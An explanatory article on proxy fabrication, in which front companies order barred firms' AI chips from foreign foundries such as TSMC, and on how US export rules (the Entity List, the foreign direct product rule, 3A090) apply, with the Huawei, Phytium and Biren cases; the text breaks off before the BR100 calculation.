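# Proxy fabrication of AI chips: how barred companies get chips made at foreign foundries, and how this differs from smuggling

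## What proxy fabrication is

In proxy fabrication, a company barred from buying advanced chips designs a chip, and a second company orders it from a foreign factory as if the design were its own. The known large case is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, which US rules have kept from using the best foreign factories since 2020. According to the US House Select Committee on China (2026), Huawei still obtained millions of dies, the bare pieces of silicon at the heart of chips, for its AI processors in 2023 and 2024. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, made them on orders from Sophgo, a Chinese design firm. TrendForce (2024) reported that Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei.

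The trick works only because the company whose name is on a chip is usually not the company that makes it.

### From design file to finished chip

Nvidia, in California, designs the H100, a processor that has become a common yardstick for AI computing power. It has no factory to make the chip, so it sends a design file describing the shape of every layer of the circuit to TSMC in Taiwan. AMD and Apple also send their designs to TSMC (GZERO Media, 2024). TSMC uses the file to make masks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. Its machines project the patterns one after another onto a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and deposit and etch material between exposures. This takes months. A finished wafer holds about sixty copies of a circuit as large as the H100's, which are sawn apart into individual dies.

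A company that makes chips to other people's designs is a foundry. US rules use the clumsier "front-end fabricator" for the same thing.

The die in a large AI chip is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's supply. Someone then has to mount the dies and memory on one base, seal the package and test it. TSMC can do this itself, as it does for the H100, but a customer can also take its wafers to a separate packaging company, which the rules call an OSAT ("outsourced semiconductor assembly and test").

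Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs Huawei's processors, and TrendForce describes two main ways in which Huawei has had its AI chips made, at TSMC or at the Chinese foundry SMIC. Industry sources whom TrendForce cited in October 2024 described a covert version of the TSMC path, in which a third party orders the chips and ships them back to China for cutting and packaging. In that case the foundry handles only the silicon, and another company in another country carries out the step that would make it recognisable as an AI processor.

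A front company's order also gets Huawei only part of what it needs, because the memory has to come from somewhere else. According to TrendForce, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggested in a report that Huawei may have bought much of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung, potentially through shell companies, before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024. Only 75% of Huawei's AI chips survive packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The number of dies is therefore well above the number of working processors.

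### BIS, its regulations and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS describes as covering most commercial goods, particularly "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The State Department controls exports of weapons themselves.

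The EAR continue to apply to an item as it moves around the world. Besides exports from the United States, they cover the reexport, which BIS's *Part 734* defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and the "transfer (in-country)", which BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines as a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. So if a Chinese front company receives controlled dies from Taiwan and hands them to Huawei in Shenzhen, the EAR regulate both the shipment from Taiwan and the handover inside China. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under US law because of the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad with US technology or equipment.

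A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR otherwise forbid. Whether a shipment needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Advanced AI chips fall under control category 3A090, which BIS defines by performance. A chip that meets the 3A090 threshold needs a licence to go to China. Since November 2023 it has also needed one to go to a company headquartered in China, or in any other country under a US arms embargo, even if the company operates elsewhere. A Chinese firm therefore can't avoid the requirement by buying through its own branch in Singapore. BIS confirmed that reading this year, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

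The Entity List, which includes Huawei, instead names parties that US officials reasonably believe to be involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of becoming so. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides who goes on it. Each entry has its own licence requirement, which can be as broad as "all items subject to the EAR" and, according to BIS's *Entity List*, is in addition to every other requirement in the regulations. Under the rule published by BIS, the requirement applies whenever a listed entity is a party to the transaction, including as the end user or the buyer on the invoice.

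A list of names can miss related companies. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that many entries cover only parts of a firm and certain named subsidiaries. Its example is Honor, which Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed business with US suppliers. In September 2025 BIS tried to extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) records a suspension until 9 November 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a later notice extending the suspension. Even when in force, the ownership test would miss a front company in which the hidden customer holds no shares.

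### The term and a working definition

"Proxy fabrication" is an analysts' term. Erich Grunewald used it in an early 2026 article on China's sources of computing power, which listed it as one of four ways China acquires AI chips, along with legal imports, domestic production and smuggling. Legal imports can include the Nvidia H200 and similar chips, because BIS has reviewed applications to sell them to China case by case since January 2026, under the policy in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

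No statute defines proxy fabrication, and neither do the EAR. Perhaps the nearest official wording is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which refers to foreign parties "illicitly fabricating restricted ICs" (integrated circuits, that is, chips). A working definition needs four parts, all present at once:

- The chip is the barred party's own design.
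- A foundry outside that party's country makes it.
- A front company places the order in its own name and hides the real customer.
- Nobody has obtained the BIS licence that the transaction requires.

Here, a barred company is either one on the Entity List or an unlisted Chinese company whose chip is too powerful for it to receive. Both restrictions apply to Huawei's AI processors.

### Four cases near the edge

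Suppose a trading company in Singapore buys a server full of Nvidia chips, tells the seller that the server will stay in Singapore, and ships it to China. American prosecutors allege much the same in several current cases. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on chip tracking, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, was under arrest on 1 October 2026 on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore on false end-user paperwork. Such schemes involve a front company and no licence, as proxy fabrication does, but they are smuggling because Nvidia designed the chips and lawfully ordered them from TSMC, and the deception started only once there was a finished product to divert. A smuggler has to lie about who is buying, while a proxy usually has to lie about what the chip is as well, because the foundry has never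 seen the design before and depends on the customer to describe it.

A Huawei chip made in Shanghai also falls outside the definition, because it is produced domestically by a Chinese foundry that knows it is working for Huawei. One example is the processor in Huawei's Mate60 Pro phone. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* recounts that Huawei's HiSilicon designed it and SMIC, which has its headquarters in Shanghai, manufactured it.

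In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on Huawei's AI processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The guidance presumes that someone, at some stage, needed a BIS authorisation for these chips and did not get it. Under a provision called General Prohibition 10, anyone who then uses, sells, finances or repairs one risks a violation, inside or outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). Because a missing licence alone does not distinguish the routes by which barred companies get chips, the distinction depends on where the die was made and whether the foundry knew its customer. A die made in Taiwan for a hidden buyer therefore counts as proxy fabrication even if it is packaged in China.

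A Chinese firm that orders a permitted chip, such as a phone processor, from TSMC under its own name is doing ordinary business. If the same firm ordered an AI chip above the performance limit and understated the chip's performance, it would be breaking the rules, but without using a proxy.

Honest orders have just become much harder to place. Under a BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026, a foundry must presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip if it is made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below and meets certain transistor-count criteria. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) reports from the rule's preamble that a designer whose parent company is in China can no longer rebut that presumption unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. In practice a Chinese designer will have to seek approval, because only designers with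 headquarters in Taiwan or certain listed partner countries can qualify as "authorised", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Within days TSMC reportedly paused several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked them, according to a Nikkei Asia story relayed by Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (2026). The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about ten years old, and the chips in question go into televisions and cars as well as phones.

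Finally, a Chinese company may rent time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. The company doesn't design, order or take possession of any chips, so this is neither proxy fabrication nor smuggling. It also falls outside the four routes, because China acquires no hardware. For years BIS's published view was that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The rule of November 2026 changed that by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. An H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*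 (2026). BIS may not have the power to regulate remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had backed a bill to give it this authority, and that the bill has not become law.

### In what sense it is a loophole

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to BIS in August 2026 about "the loophole that Huawei and Sophgo exploited". The word "loophole" is common in writing on the subject but slightly misleading, because it usually means something the law permits but its makers would not have wanted. Export controls on chips have had several loopholes of that kind. After BIS restricted the A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions whose slower links between chips put them just below the limits. This was legal until BIS changed the limits a year later. Renting chips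 abroad was a loophole in the same sense.

Proxy fabrication was never legal. A foundry needs a licence to make Huawei's chips with US equipment, even if the order is in the name of Sophgo or another company, because Huawei is still the end user. BIS interprets its control over companies headquartered in China the same way. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, it says the control has always covered shipments on behalf of such companies, including those that the company of concern bought indirectly.

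The controls had a gap because foundries could not easily check customers' claims. Moolenaar said Chinese companies or their fronts "could simply lie to TSMC" about a chip's specifications and end user. BIS had similarly reported in January 2025 that it had observed persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and even from the file it can be hard to tell how fast the chip will run. If the customer takes the dies elsewhere for packaging, the foundry does not see the finished product.

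The law also gave the foundry limited reason to question its customers closely. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that oblige a seller to ask further questions, but many duties under the EAR depend on "knowledge", which means actually knowing something or being aware that it is highly probable. The Congressional Research Service notes that this standard limits firms' liability for the end use of their exports. A front company therefore gets the chips made and also gives the foundry a plausible customer, so the foundry can say it did not know if the scheme comes to light.

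## The Huawei rule of 2020

When Sophgo ordered Huawei's dies from TSMC, a Chinese company was buying Chinese-designed chips from a factory in Taiwan. Before 2020, US law did not cover most deals of that kind. In two steps, in May and August of that year, BIS claimed jurisdiction over chips made with American software or machines whenever Huawei has a part in the deal.

### What the 2019 listing missed

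BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019 and added 46 more affiliates that August (BIS, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, 2020). The listed affiliates included HiSilicon. Once a Huawei company was listed, anyone sending it an item "subject to the EAR" needed a licence.

The weakness was in the phrase "subject to the EAR". According to the law firm WSGR, that phrase covers four kinds of item: anything shipped from the United States, anything of US origin wherever it now is, foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts, and foreign goods that are the direct product of certain US technology.

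Before the 2020 rule, US export controls generally didn't cover a HiSilicon processor made in Taiwan. It was not of US origin and never passed through the US. For goods going to China, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets the permitted share of controlled US content at 25% of the product's value, and a foundry's American machines don't count towards it because they stay in the factory. The direct product rule came closer to covering the processor, because it depends on how a product was made rather than what it contains. But that rule, which dates from 1959, was meant to control sensitive goods. It applied only if the foreign product was itself under national security controls or was one of certain military and space items, and a processor for a phone or a base station usually wasn't.

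A year after the listing, a Taiwanese foundry could therefore still make HiSilicon's chips on American machines without a licence. The Commerce Department called such production an effort to undermine US export controls and promised to "narrowly and strategically target" Huawei's supply of chips, according to the Benton Institute's *Commerce Dept Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*.

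### From May to August 2020

The first version of the new rule took effect on 15 May 2020. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) added a "footnote 1" to the Entity List and applied it to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. If one of these companies designed a chip with certain American software, such as circuit-layout programs, the design became subject to the EAR. A chip that a foundry made from a Huawei design also became subject to the EAR if essential equipment in the plant derived from US technology. The Commerce Department's announcement, carried by the trade journal AJOT as *Restricts Products Designed and Produced with U.S. Technologies*, required a licence for such items only when there was knowledge that they were going to Huawei or a listed affiliate. Foundries that had already started on Huawei's wafers had until 14 September to ship them.

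This version applied only if the design was Huawei's and the chip was going to Huawei. A foundry could still sell Huawei a chip that somebody else had designed, and commenters told BIS that the rule left Huawei with ways to keep buying. Other commenters worried that it would be unclear when a design counted as Huawei's, since many companies contribute to a modern chip. One of them asked BIS to exempt products that Huawei had not wholly or primarily developed.

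BIS dealt with both complaints by dropping the design condition. Since 17 August 2020 the control has applied to chips from covered plants "no matter from whose design" whenever Huawei is a party to the deal in some capacity. BIS turned down a request to exempt older processes such as 28, 65 and 130 nanometres, and another to move the September deadline to mid-November. It also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, many of them cloud-computing units, bringing the number of listed Huawei companies to 153. BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence to supply any of them, but it reviews applications case by case for goods that can support only telecoms equipment below the 5G level.

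The May version of the rule depended on who had designed the chip, so a front company could have hidden a violation by lying about the designer. Since August 2020, the foundry has needed to know whether Huawei is behind the order, regardless of who designed the chip, and a proxy lies about that as well.

### The conditions in the current text

BIS (2022) moved the rule from the footnote to § 734.9 of the EAR without changing its core. The rule applies only if three conditions are all met.

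The item must depend on US technology in one of two ways. It can be the direct product of listed US software or technology, such as a circuit layout drawn with American design software. Or it can come from a plant that is itself the direct product of listed US technology, or that has a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and told a commenter that listed equipment involved in any stage of production counts as essential. One machine is therefore enough, even if it was built outside the United States, as long as it was built with US technology. All advanced foundries have such machines, so in practice this condition is nearly always met.

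The rule applies only if Huawei is involved. Huawei can be the buyer, an intermediate or ultimate consignee (a party that receives the goods along the way or at the end) or the end user. The rule also applies if the item will go into something Huawei produces, buys or orders, or will help to make or develop it. Huawei therefore need not be named on any invoice or receive anything. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of questions and answers for industry, describes a case in which unlisted companies do all the production and never send the listed company anything. The wafer may still need a licence, because the listed company could have placed the order.

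The rule also requires "knowledge" of Huawei's involvement, which can be awareness of a high probability rather than certainty. Under the definition that BIS (2004) quoted, investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A foundry therefore can't plead ignorance of a suspicious email it refused to open, though it has a much better case if it asked sensible questions and got plausible lies.

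The regulation says only that "there is 'knowledge'", without specifying whose. Under a literal reading, the front company's knowledge might bring the chips under the EAR for everyone who handles them, including the deceived foundry. But *General Prohibition No. 3*, BIS's 2020 guide to the rule, puts the conditions as yes-or-no questions to the person making the shipment, starting with whether "you" have knowledge, and a licence is required only if every answer is yes. The industry answers of 2022 likewise depend on what the wafer maker knows. The sensible reading is that each company in the chain is responsible for what it knew itself.

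In 2020, chip companies asked BIS how they could look that deeply into their customers' supply and design chains. BIS referred them to the definition of knowledge and to its existing "know your customer" guidance, so the amount of checking required did not change. BIS's 2022 answers are stricter once a supplier has partial knowledge. If it knows that part of what it sells to a customer will end up with Huawei, but not which part, it has to ask. If the customer won't tell, the supplier needs a licence for everything it sends that customer. But this only helps when the customer is evasive, and a good front company will readily say that nothing is going to Huawei.

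### Why no border has to be crossed

A chip that meets these conditions is subject to the EAR, but a violation also requires a prohibited act. BIS's *General Prohibitions* lists the ten basic bans in the EAR, and the third covers direct products. Without a licence, no one may export such a product from abroad, reexport it, or transfer it within a country.

The ban on transfers inside one country makes a handover in Taiwan risky. If a foundry in Hsinchu delivers wafers to a front company's warehouse in Taipei and the real user is Huawei, the delivery can be a violation even before the wafers leave Taiwan.

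Sending wafers to a packaging company can also require a licence. According to BIS's 2022 answers, moving a covered item "from one party to another for further processing" needs one at any stage of production. A foundry could argue that no transfer has taken place because the packager assembles the chip for someone else and isn't a new end user in any ordinary sense. The rule also covers unfinished wafers on the same terms as finished chips. *Commerce Simplifies—But Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, identifies the coverage of unfinished wafers as new explicit guidance in the August text.

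General Prohibition Three regulates the export, reexport and transfer of wafers, not their manufacture. A foundry that made wafers for Huawei but kept them would not yet have violated it. In that sense, BIS's phrase "illicitly fabricating" is imprecise.

A foundry that knowingly makes wafers for an unlicensed delivery to Huawei is at risk before the wafers ship. General Prohibition Ten, which makes it risky to buy or repair an unlicensed Huawei chip, also applies to anyone who knows that a violation is about to occur. The dealings it forbids include ordering, storing, transporting and selling. Manufacturing isn't among them, but a foundry can hardly fill an order without selling and storing the wafers. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR on violations, also prohibits attempts and conspiracies.

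### Design files sent from China

In October 2022 BIS added a separate direct product rule for advanced computing chips, now § 734.9(h), which applies whether or not Huawei is involved. It covers chips in control category 3A090 and the technology for making them, which can include the design file a customer sends to the foundry.

Under the BIS rules in force in August 2026, a design file for such a chip is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of listed US software or technology and was developed for the production of a mask, a wafer or a die by a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. So if engineers in Shenzhen lay out an AI processor with American software and send the file to a foundry in Taiwan, the file itself can be under US control. Section 742.6(a)(6) sets the licence requirement. A proxy order could therefore involve a violation before the foundry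 makes anything. Engineers who used only Chinese design software might keep the file outside the rule, but the wafers would still come under it because of the foundry's machines.

The paragraph on chips reaches further than the one on files. It covers a 3A090 chip when there is knowledge that it is destined for "any location worldwide". Anyone who ships a chip knows that it is going somewhere, so the knowledge condition excludes almost nobody. A foundry's ignorance of Huawei's involvement therefore doesn't keep an AI processor outside the EAR, though a chip that is subject to the EAR doesn't necessarily need a licence.

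BIS amended § 734.9 fifteen times between March 2022 and September 2025, so each order is subject to the wording in force on the day of shipment.

### One order, from file to delivery

Here is an invented case under the August 2026 text. Larkspur is a small design firm in Singapore in which Huawei owns no shares. It orders 500 wafers from a Taiwanese foundry, or about 30,000 dies at roughly sixty per wafer. Larkspur says the chip processes video for security cameras, but it is a Huawei AI processor that meets the 3A090 threshold. The wafers will go by truck to a packaging company elsewhere in Taiwan, and the finished chips will be flown to Shenzhen. Nobody has applied for a licence.

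1. Huawei's engineers drew the layout with American software, and Larkspur passes it to the foundry. The file comes under § 734.9(h). It can also come under the Huawei rule, because someone will use it to produce a component that Huawei has in effect ordered. Both Huawei and Larkspur know all the facts.
2. The foundry makes the wafers using, among other things, American etching and inspection machines. The technology condition is now met for the wafers as well. The foundry has not yet carried out a regulated act.
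3. The truck takes the wafers to the packaging company. BIS would treat this as a transfer within Taiwan. Huawei is the end user, so it is involved. The foundry, however, believes the story about security cameras. The Huawei rule does not apply to what the foundry has done, because it lacked knowledge, but § 734.9(h) still does.
4. The packaging company sends the chips to Shenzhen on Larkspur's instructions. A 3A090 chip needs a licence to go to China whoever is receiving it, and under the Huawei rule Larkspur needs one as well. This is the plainest violation in the sequence.
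5. A Chinese data centre buys the processors, aware of how Huawei got them. General Prohibition Ten applies to the purchase, and to anyone who later finances or repairs the chips with the same awareness.

Suppose Larkspur had instead ordered a phone processor for Huawei, well below the AI threshold. Section 734.9(h) would not apply, nor would the licence requirement for sending 3A090 chips to China. Only the Huawei rule could apply, and the foundry's own deliveries would fall outside the EAR because it did not know the chips were for Huawei. Larkspur did know, so it would still be in breach.

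### Who is liable when the foundry is deceived

The Huawei rule applies to a shipment only if somebody knows about Huawei's involvement. Once a company has broken a rule, however, it generally can't escape a civil penalty because it didn't mean to. The basic ban in § 764.2(a) forbids anyone to take part in a transaction contrary to the EAR, and it contains no condition about knowledge or intent. Lawyers call this strict liability. A crime requires wilfulness, and the maximum penalty is a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

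Strict liability applies only if there is a violation, and a deceived foundry does not violate the Huawei rule, so it would not be liable for making the phone processor. It may be liable for the AI processor. That chip is subject to the EAR because of what it is, and BIS counts indirect purchases by Chinese companies, so in BIS's view the truck journey in Taiwan would have needed a licence. The foundry could then face a civil penalty even though it believed everything Larkspur told it. It would reply that it could not have known who the customer was. That defence would be much weaker if Larkspur were openly Chinese, as Sophgo is, with its headquarters in Shenzhen, because the foundry would know the customer's nationality and only the chip's performance would be in dispute.

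A foundry may also learn partway through an order that the chips are for Huawei. If an engineer recognises the layout from published photographs of a Huawei processor after 300 wafers of a 500-wafer order, the foundry has knowledge from then on, and the Huawei rule and General Prohibition Ten both apply to the remaining 200. Read literally, General Prohibition Ten bars the foundry from selling, transporting, storing or disposing of those wafers if it knows that someone intends a violation, so it can do very little with them until BIS gives permission. The foundry also has a reason to report what it has found, because BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor when it sets a civil penalty, and a deliberate decision to keep quiet about a significant violation as an aggravating one.

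Larkspur has no comparable defence. It arranged an unlicensed shipment that it knew was for Huawei. It also acted with intent to evade the EAR, which is itself a violation under § 764.2(h). The evasion ban is useful against front companies because BIS doesn't have to show that the deceived foundry broke any rule. Causing someone else's violation is also an offence, but it is harder to prove when the foundry may not have committed a violation.

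The ban on false statements covers only those made to US officials, either directly or "indirectly through any other person", including those made in order to bring about an export or transfer. If the foundry repeats Larkspur's story about security cameras in a report to BIS, Larkspur has plainly broken the ban. If the story never gets past the foundry's sales office, a violation is more arguable, and evasion is the safer charge.

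Huawei, the hidden buyer, is liable for soliciting the violation, for conspiring in it, for buying goods it knew were unlicensed and for evasion. Penalties would be hard to collect because Huawei is based in China, and the threat of losing access to American goods has less force because Huawei is already on the Entity List. Of the companies involved, the foundry has the most to lose from a US penalty, and it may be the only one that didn't know what was going on.

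### The charge of overreach

Under the Huawei rule, a Taiwanese company needs permission from Washington to sell a product it made in Taiwan to a customer in China. Critics argue that the United States has no authority to require this, or at least not as broadly as it now does.

International law normally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory, what its own nationals do, and conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. The US government relies on a further ground, the protective principle, which lets a state regulate foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens its security, such as by spying on it or counterfeiting its currency. The critics mostly accept that this principle could justify a ban on sending military goods to a military buyer. They object that the 2020 rule is not limited to sensitive products. Older versions of the direct product rule required a sensitive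 US input, a sensitive product and a worrying destination. For Huawei, BIS dropped the product condition, so in principle the rule covers a car or a robot vacuum cleaner if a chip inside it came from a plant the rule covers. BIS has applied it to Seagate's hard drives, which most customers can buy without a licence.

The critics also doubt the motive. BIS has extended similar treatment to close to a hundred companies that it links to Chinese AI. In November 2025 it suspended its rule on companies owned by listed parties in a deal in which China eased its rare-earth export restrictions. The critics ask why BIS would trade away a rule if it were essential to security. A World Trade Organization panel, ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, held that members may generally define their own essential security interests but must do so in good faith, and may not relabel a trade interest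 as a security interest.

The argument under American law is about the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers. The act authorises controls on items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether Americans or foreigners handle them. Critics take this to mean jurisdiction that already existed, and say that Congress gave BIS no authority to create more by writing a footnote. They point out that the act tells the government to confine controls it imposes alone to specific security and foreign policy purposes, and that American courts traditionally read an ambiguous statute to agree with international law.

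The US government replies that the act explicitly refers to foreign persons, and that it is the judge of its own security needs. BIS also makes the practical argument that Huawei was using American technology to get abroad what it could no longer buy from the United States. In August 2020, BIS added that gaps in the May version had put companies whose comparable goods were subject to the EAR at a disadvantage. That may be true, but it weakens the government's case because it is a commercial reason, and critics already suspect commercial motives.

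The critics' argument is stronger in the case of the vacuum cleaner than in the case of proxy fabrication. An AI processor is itself a controlled product and Huawei is a named security concern, so a rule with all the old limits could still cover Larkspur's order. The provision on design files is harder to defend, because a file's only American connection may be the software an engineer in Shenzhen used to make it.

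No court is likely to settle the question soon. The International Court of Justice would need US consent to hear a case, and a losing party at the World Trade Organization can block a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body that has no judges. In the United States, the federal appeals court in Washington read the 2018 act broadly in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, when a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, though that case concerned human rights and not direct products. Under § 734.12 of the EAR, complying with foreign law, such as Taiwan's, does not excuse a breach of US law. Foundries therefore tend to comply whatever they think of the legal theory. BIS can also deny a company access to items subject to the EAR, which include the machines a foundry needs to make chips.

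## Phytium and Biren: ordering under their own names

For years, Chinese companies could order advanced processors from TSMC under their own names. Phytium, a processor designer in Tianjin, did so until BIS put it on the Entity List in April 2021. Biren, a Shanghai start-up that designs AI chips, did so until October 2022, when BIS began to control chips by their performance. Neither is known to have used a front company.

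### Phytium, 2021

The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) described a supercomputer at a secretive military site in southwest China that simulates the heat and drag on hypersonic missiles. According to the analysts the newspaper relied on, Phytium designed the computer's processors with American software, and a factory in Taiwan full of American machinery made them. The factory belonged to TSMC, and Alchip, a firm in Taipei, did design work for Phytium. Phytium presented itself as a commercial company that hoped to become a giant like Intel.

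This trade broke no law. The article, republished by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), called it "not illegal" and hard to regulate, because the same chip can be used in a commercial data centre or a military supercomputer. The previous year's Huawei rule did not cover other companies. Taiwan News reported that TSMC said it obeyed all export controls and knew of none of its products going to military use.

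On 8 April 2021, the day after the article appeared, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Phytium and six other Chinese supercomputing organisations to its Entity List. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gave the reason: they had bought American goods for activities that support China's military. The listing required a licence for all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

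TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Phytium, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. ANI's *After US restricts trade with Beijing, Taiwan's TSMC suspends orders* (2021) reported that TSMC planned to complete Phytium's existing orders. Alchip's shares lost a quarter of their value.

TSMC may not have had to stop. In April 2021 Phytium's entry had no footnote like Huawei's, so processors made for it in Taiwan usually weren't subject to the EAR. TSMC's handling of the older orders also suggests this. The notice exempted shipments already on their way but not wafers still in the factory, so TSMC would have needed a licence to deliver those wafers if they had been subject to the EAR.

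The listing clearly restricted Phytium's access to American goods and design software. A foundry that depends on American machines also has good reason to avoid orders that a US blacklist might cover. In October 2022 BIS added separate controls on items for supercomputers in China, which narrowed the gap.

The South China Morning Post reported that in 2021 Phytium was relying on a stockpile of 7-nanometre chips, which Chinese factories could not yet make in bulk. It is unclear who makes its processors today. TSMC told its mainland Chinese customers that it would take no more orders at 7 nanometres or below from 11 November 2024, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Suspends Advanced Chip Orders For China Customers*, so the most likely maker of any advanced Phytium chips is a foundry in China.

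### From names to performance

The Congressional Research Service calls the first Trump administration's export controls mostly "actor-based", meaning that they worked by naming companies. Phytium shows the weakness of this approach, because BIS has to learn what a company is doing before it can list it, and until then the company can buy freely. The Chinese military can also get computing power from a supplier with an ordinary civilian business.

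On 7 October 2022 BIS therefore began to control the chips themselves, under the new category 3A090. It argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design of weapons and surveillance systems.

The first version of the category covered a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. The chip had to transfer at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, not counting memory. It also had to score at least 4,800 when its trillions of operations a second (TOPS) were multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on. The transfer rate mattered because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and slow links between chips leave the processors waiting for data.

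### Biren's eighth link

Biren unveiled its BR100 processor in 2022. It consists of two identical dies that TSMC made on its 7-nanometre process. The cheaper BR104 has only one die.

SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* lists the BR100 at 2,048 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 16,384 against a limit of 4,800. The chip's eight links to other Biren chips carry 64 gigabytes a second each, and a separate connection adds 128, for a total of 640 against a limit of 600. The BR100 exceeded both limits, so it needed a licence.

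Biren could not have brought the first number under its limit without ruining the chip, but the second was only 40 over. Biren cut the number of links from eight to seven, which brought the total to 576, and changed its website to match. TechNode (2022), relaying a Financial Times report, said that Biren hoped TSMC would make the redesigned chips and that Alibaba was also making one of its designs slower. An unnamed Biren engineer pointed out that there are several ways to calculate a transfer rate.

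TSMC suspended production for Biren in October 2022, before deciding whether the new US rule applied, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022). The source linked the suspension to public information that Biren's chips outperformed Nvidia's A100, which Nvidia could no longer sell in China. Biren had concluded that its chips were exempt.

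SemiAnalysis thought Biren's case was weak, for three reasons:

- The US government could not check that the eighth link was really disabled.
- The two dies in a BR100 exchange data at 896 gigabytes a second. If each die counts as a chip in its own right, that connection alone puts it over the limit. It would also put the BR104 over, because its single die has the same circuitry, switched off. If the connection doesn't count, the BR104 reaches only 384 and is exempt. BIS had given no guidance on inactive parts of a chip.
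- BIS had not said how the limits applied to wafers. A packaging company in China could turn finished wafers into complete BR100s, or take BR104s apart and pair up their dies, using equipment from before 2010.

SemiAnalysis calls the redesign an attempt to evade sanctions, which seems too strong. A designer may lawfully aim below a published limit, and Nvidia did the same when it cut the links on its China models from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. The charge would be fairer if Biren had advertised seven links but left customers able to switch on the eighth. But the objections about dies and wafers are sound and apply to any customer that has its chips packaged elsewhere.

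### The limits since October 2023

BIS dropped the transfer rate in October 2023. The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published that month rewrote 3A090 so that it depends on two other numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in AI. The formula multiplies by 2 because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Chip makers usually count both already, so TPP is normally the advertised TOPS times the bit length. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them. The figure includes every processing unit on the chip.

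The second number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is in square millimetres. It includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which in practice means the 16/14-nanometre generation and later.

A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the category, if it meets either of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more

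A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt unless its TPP reaches 4,800. These limits are still in force, and National Law Review lists no change to them among the November 2026 amendments.

Here is the calculation for the BR100, with seven links or eight:

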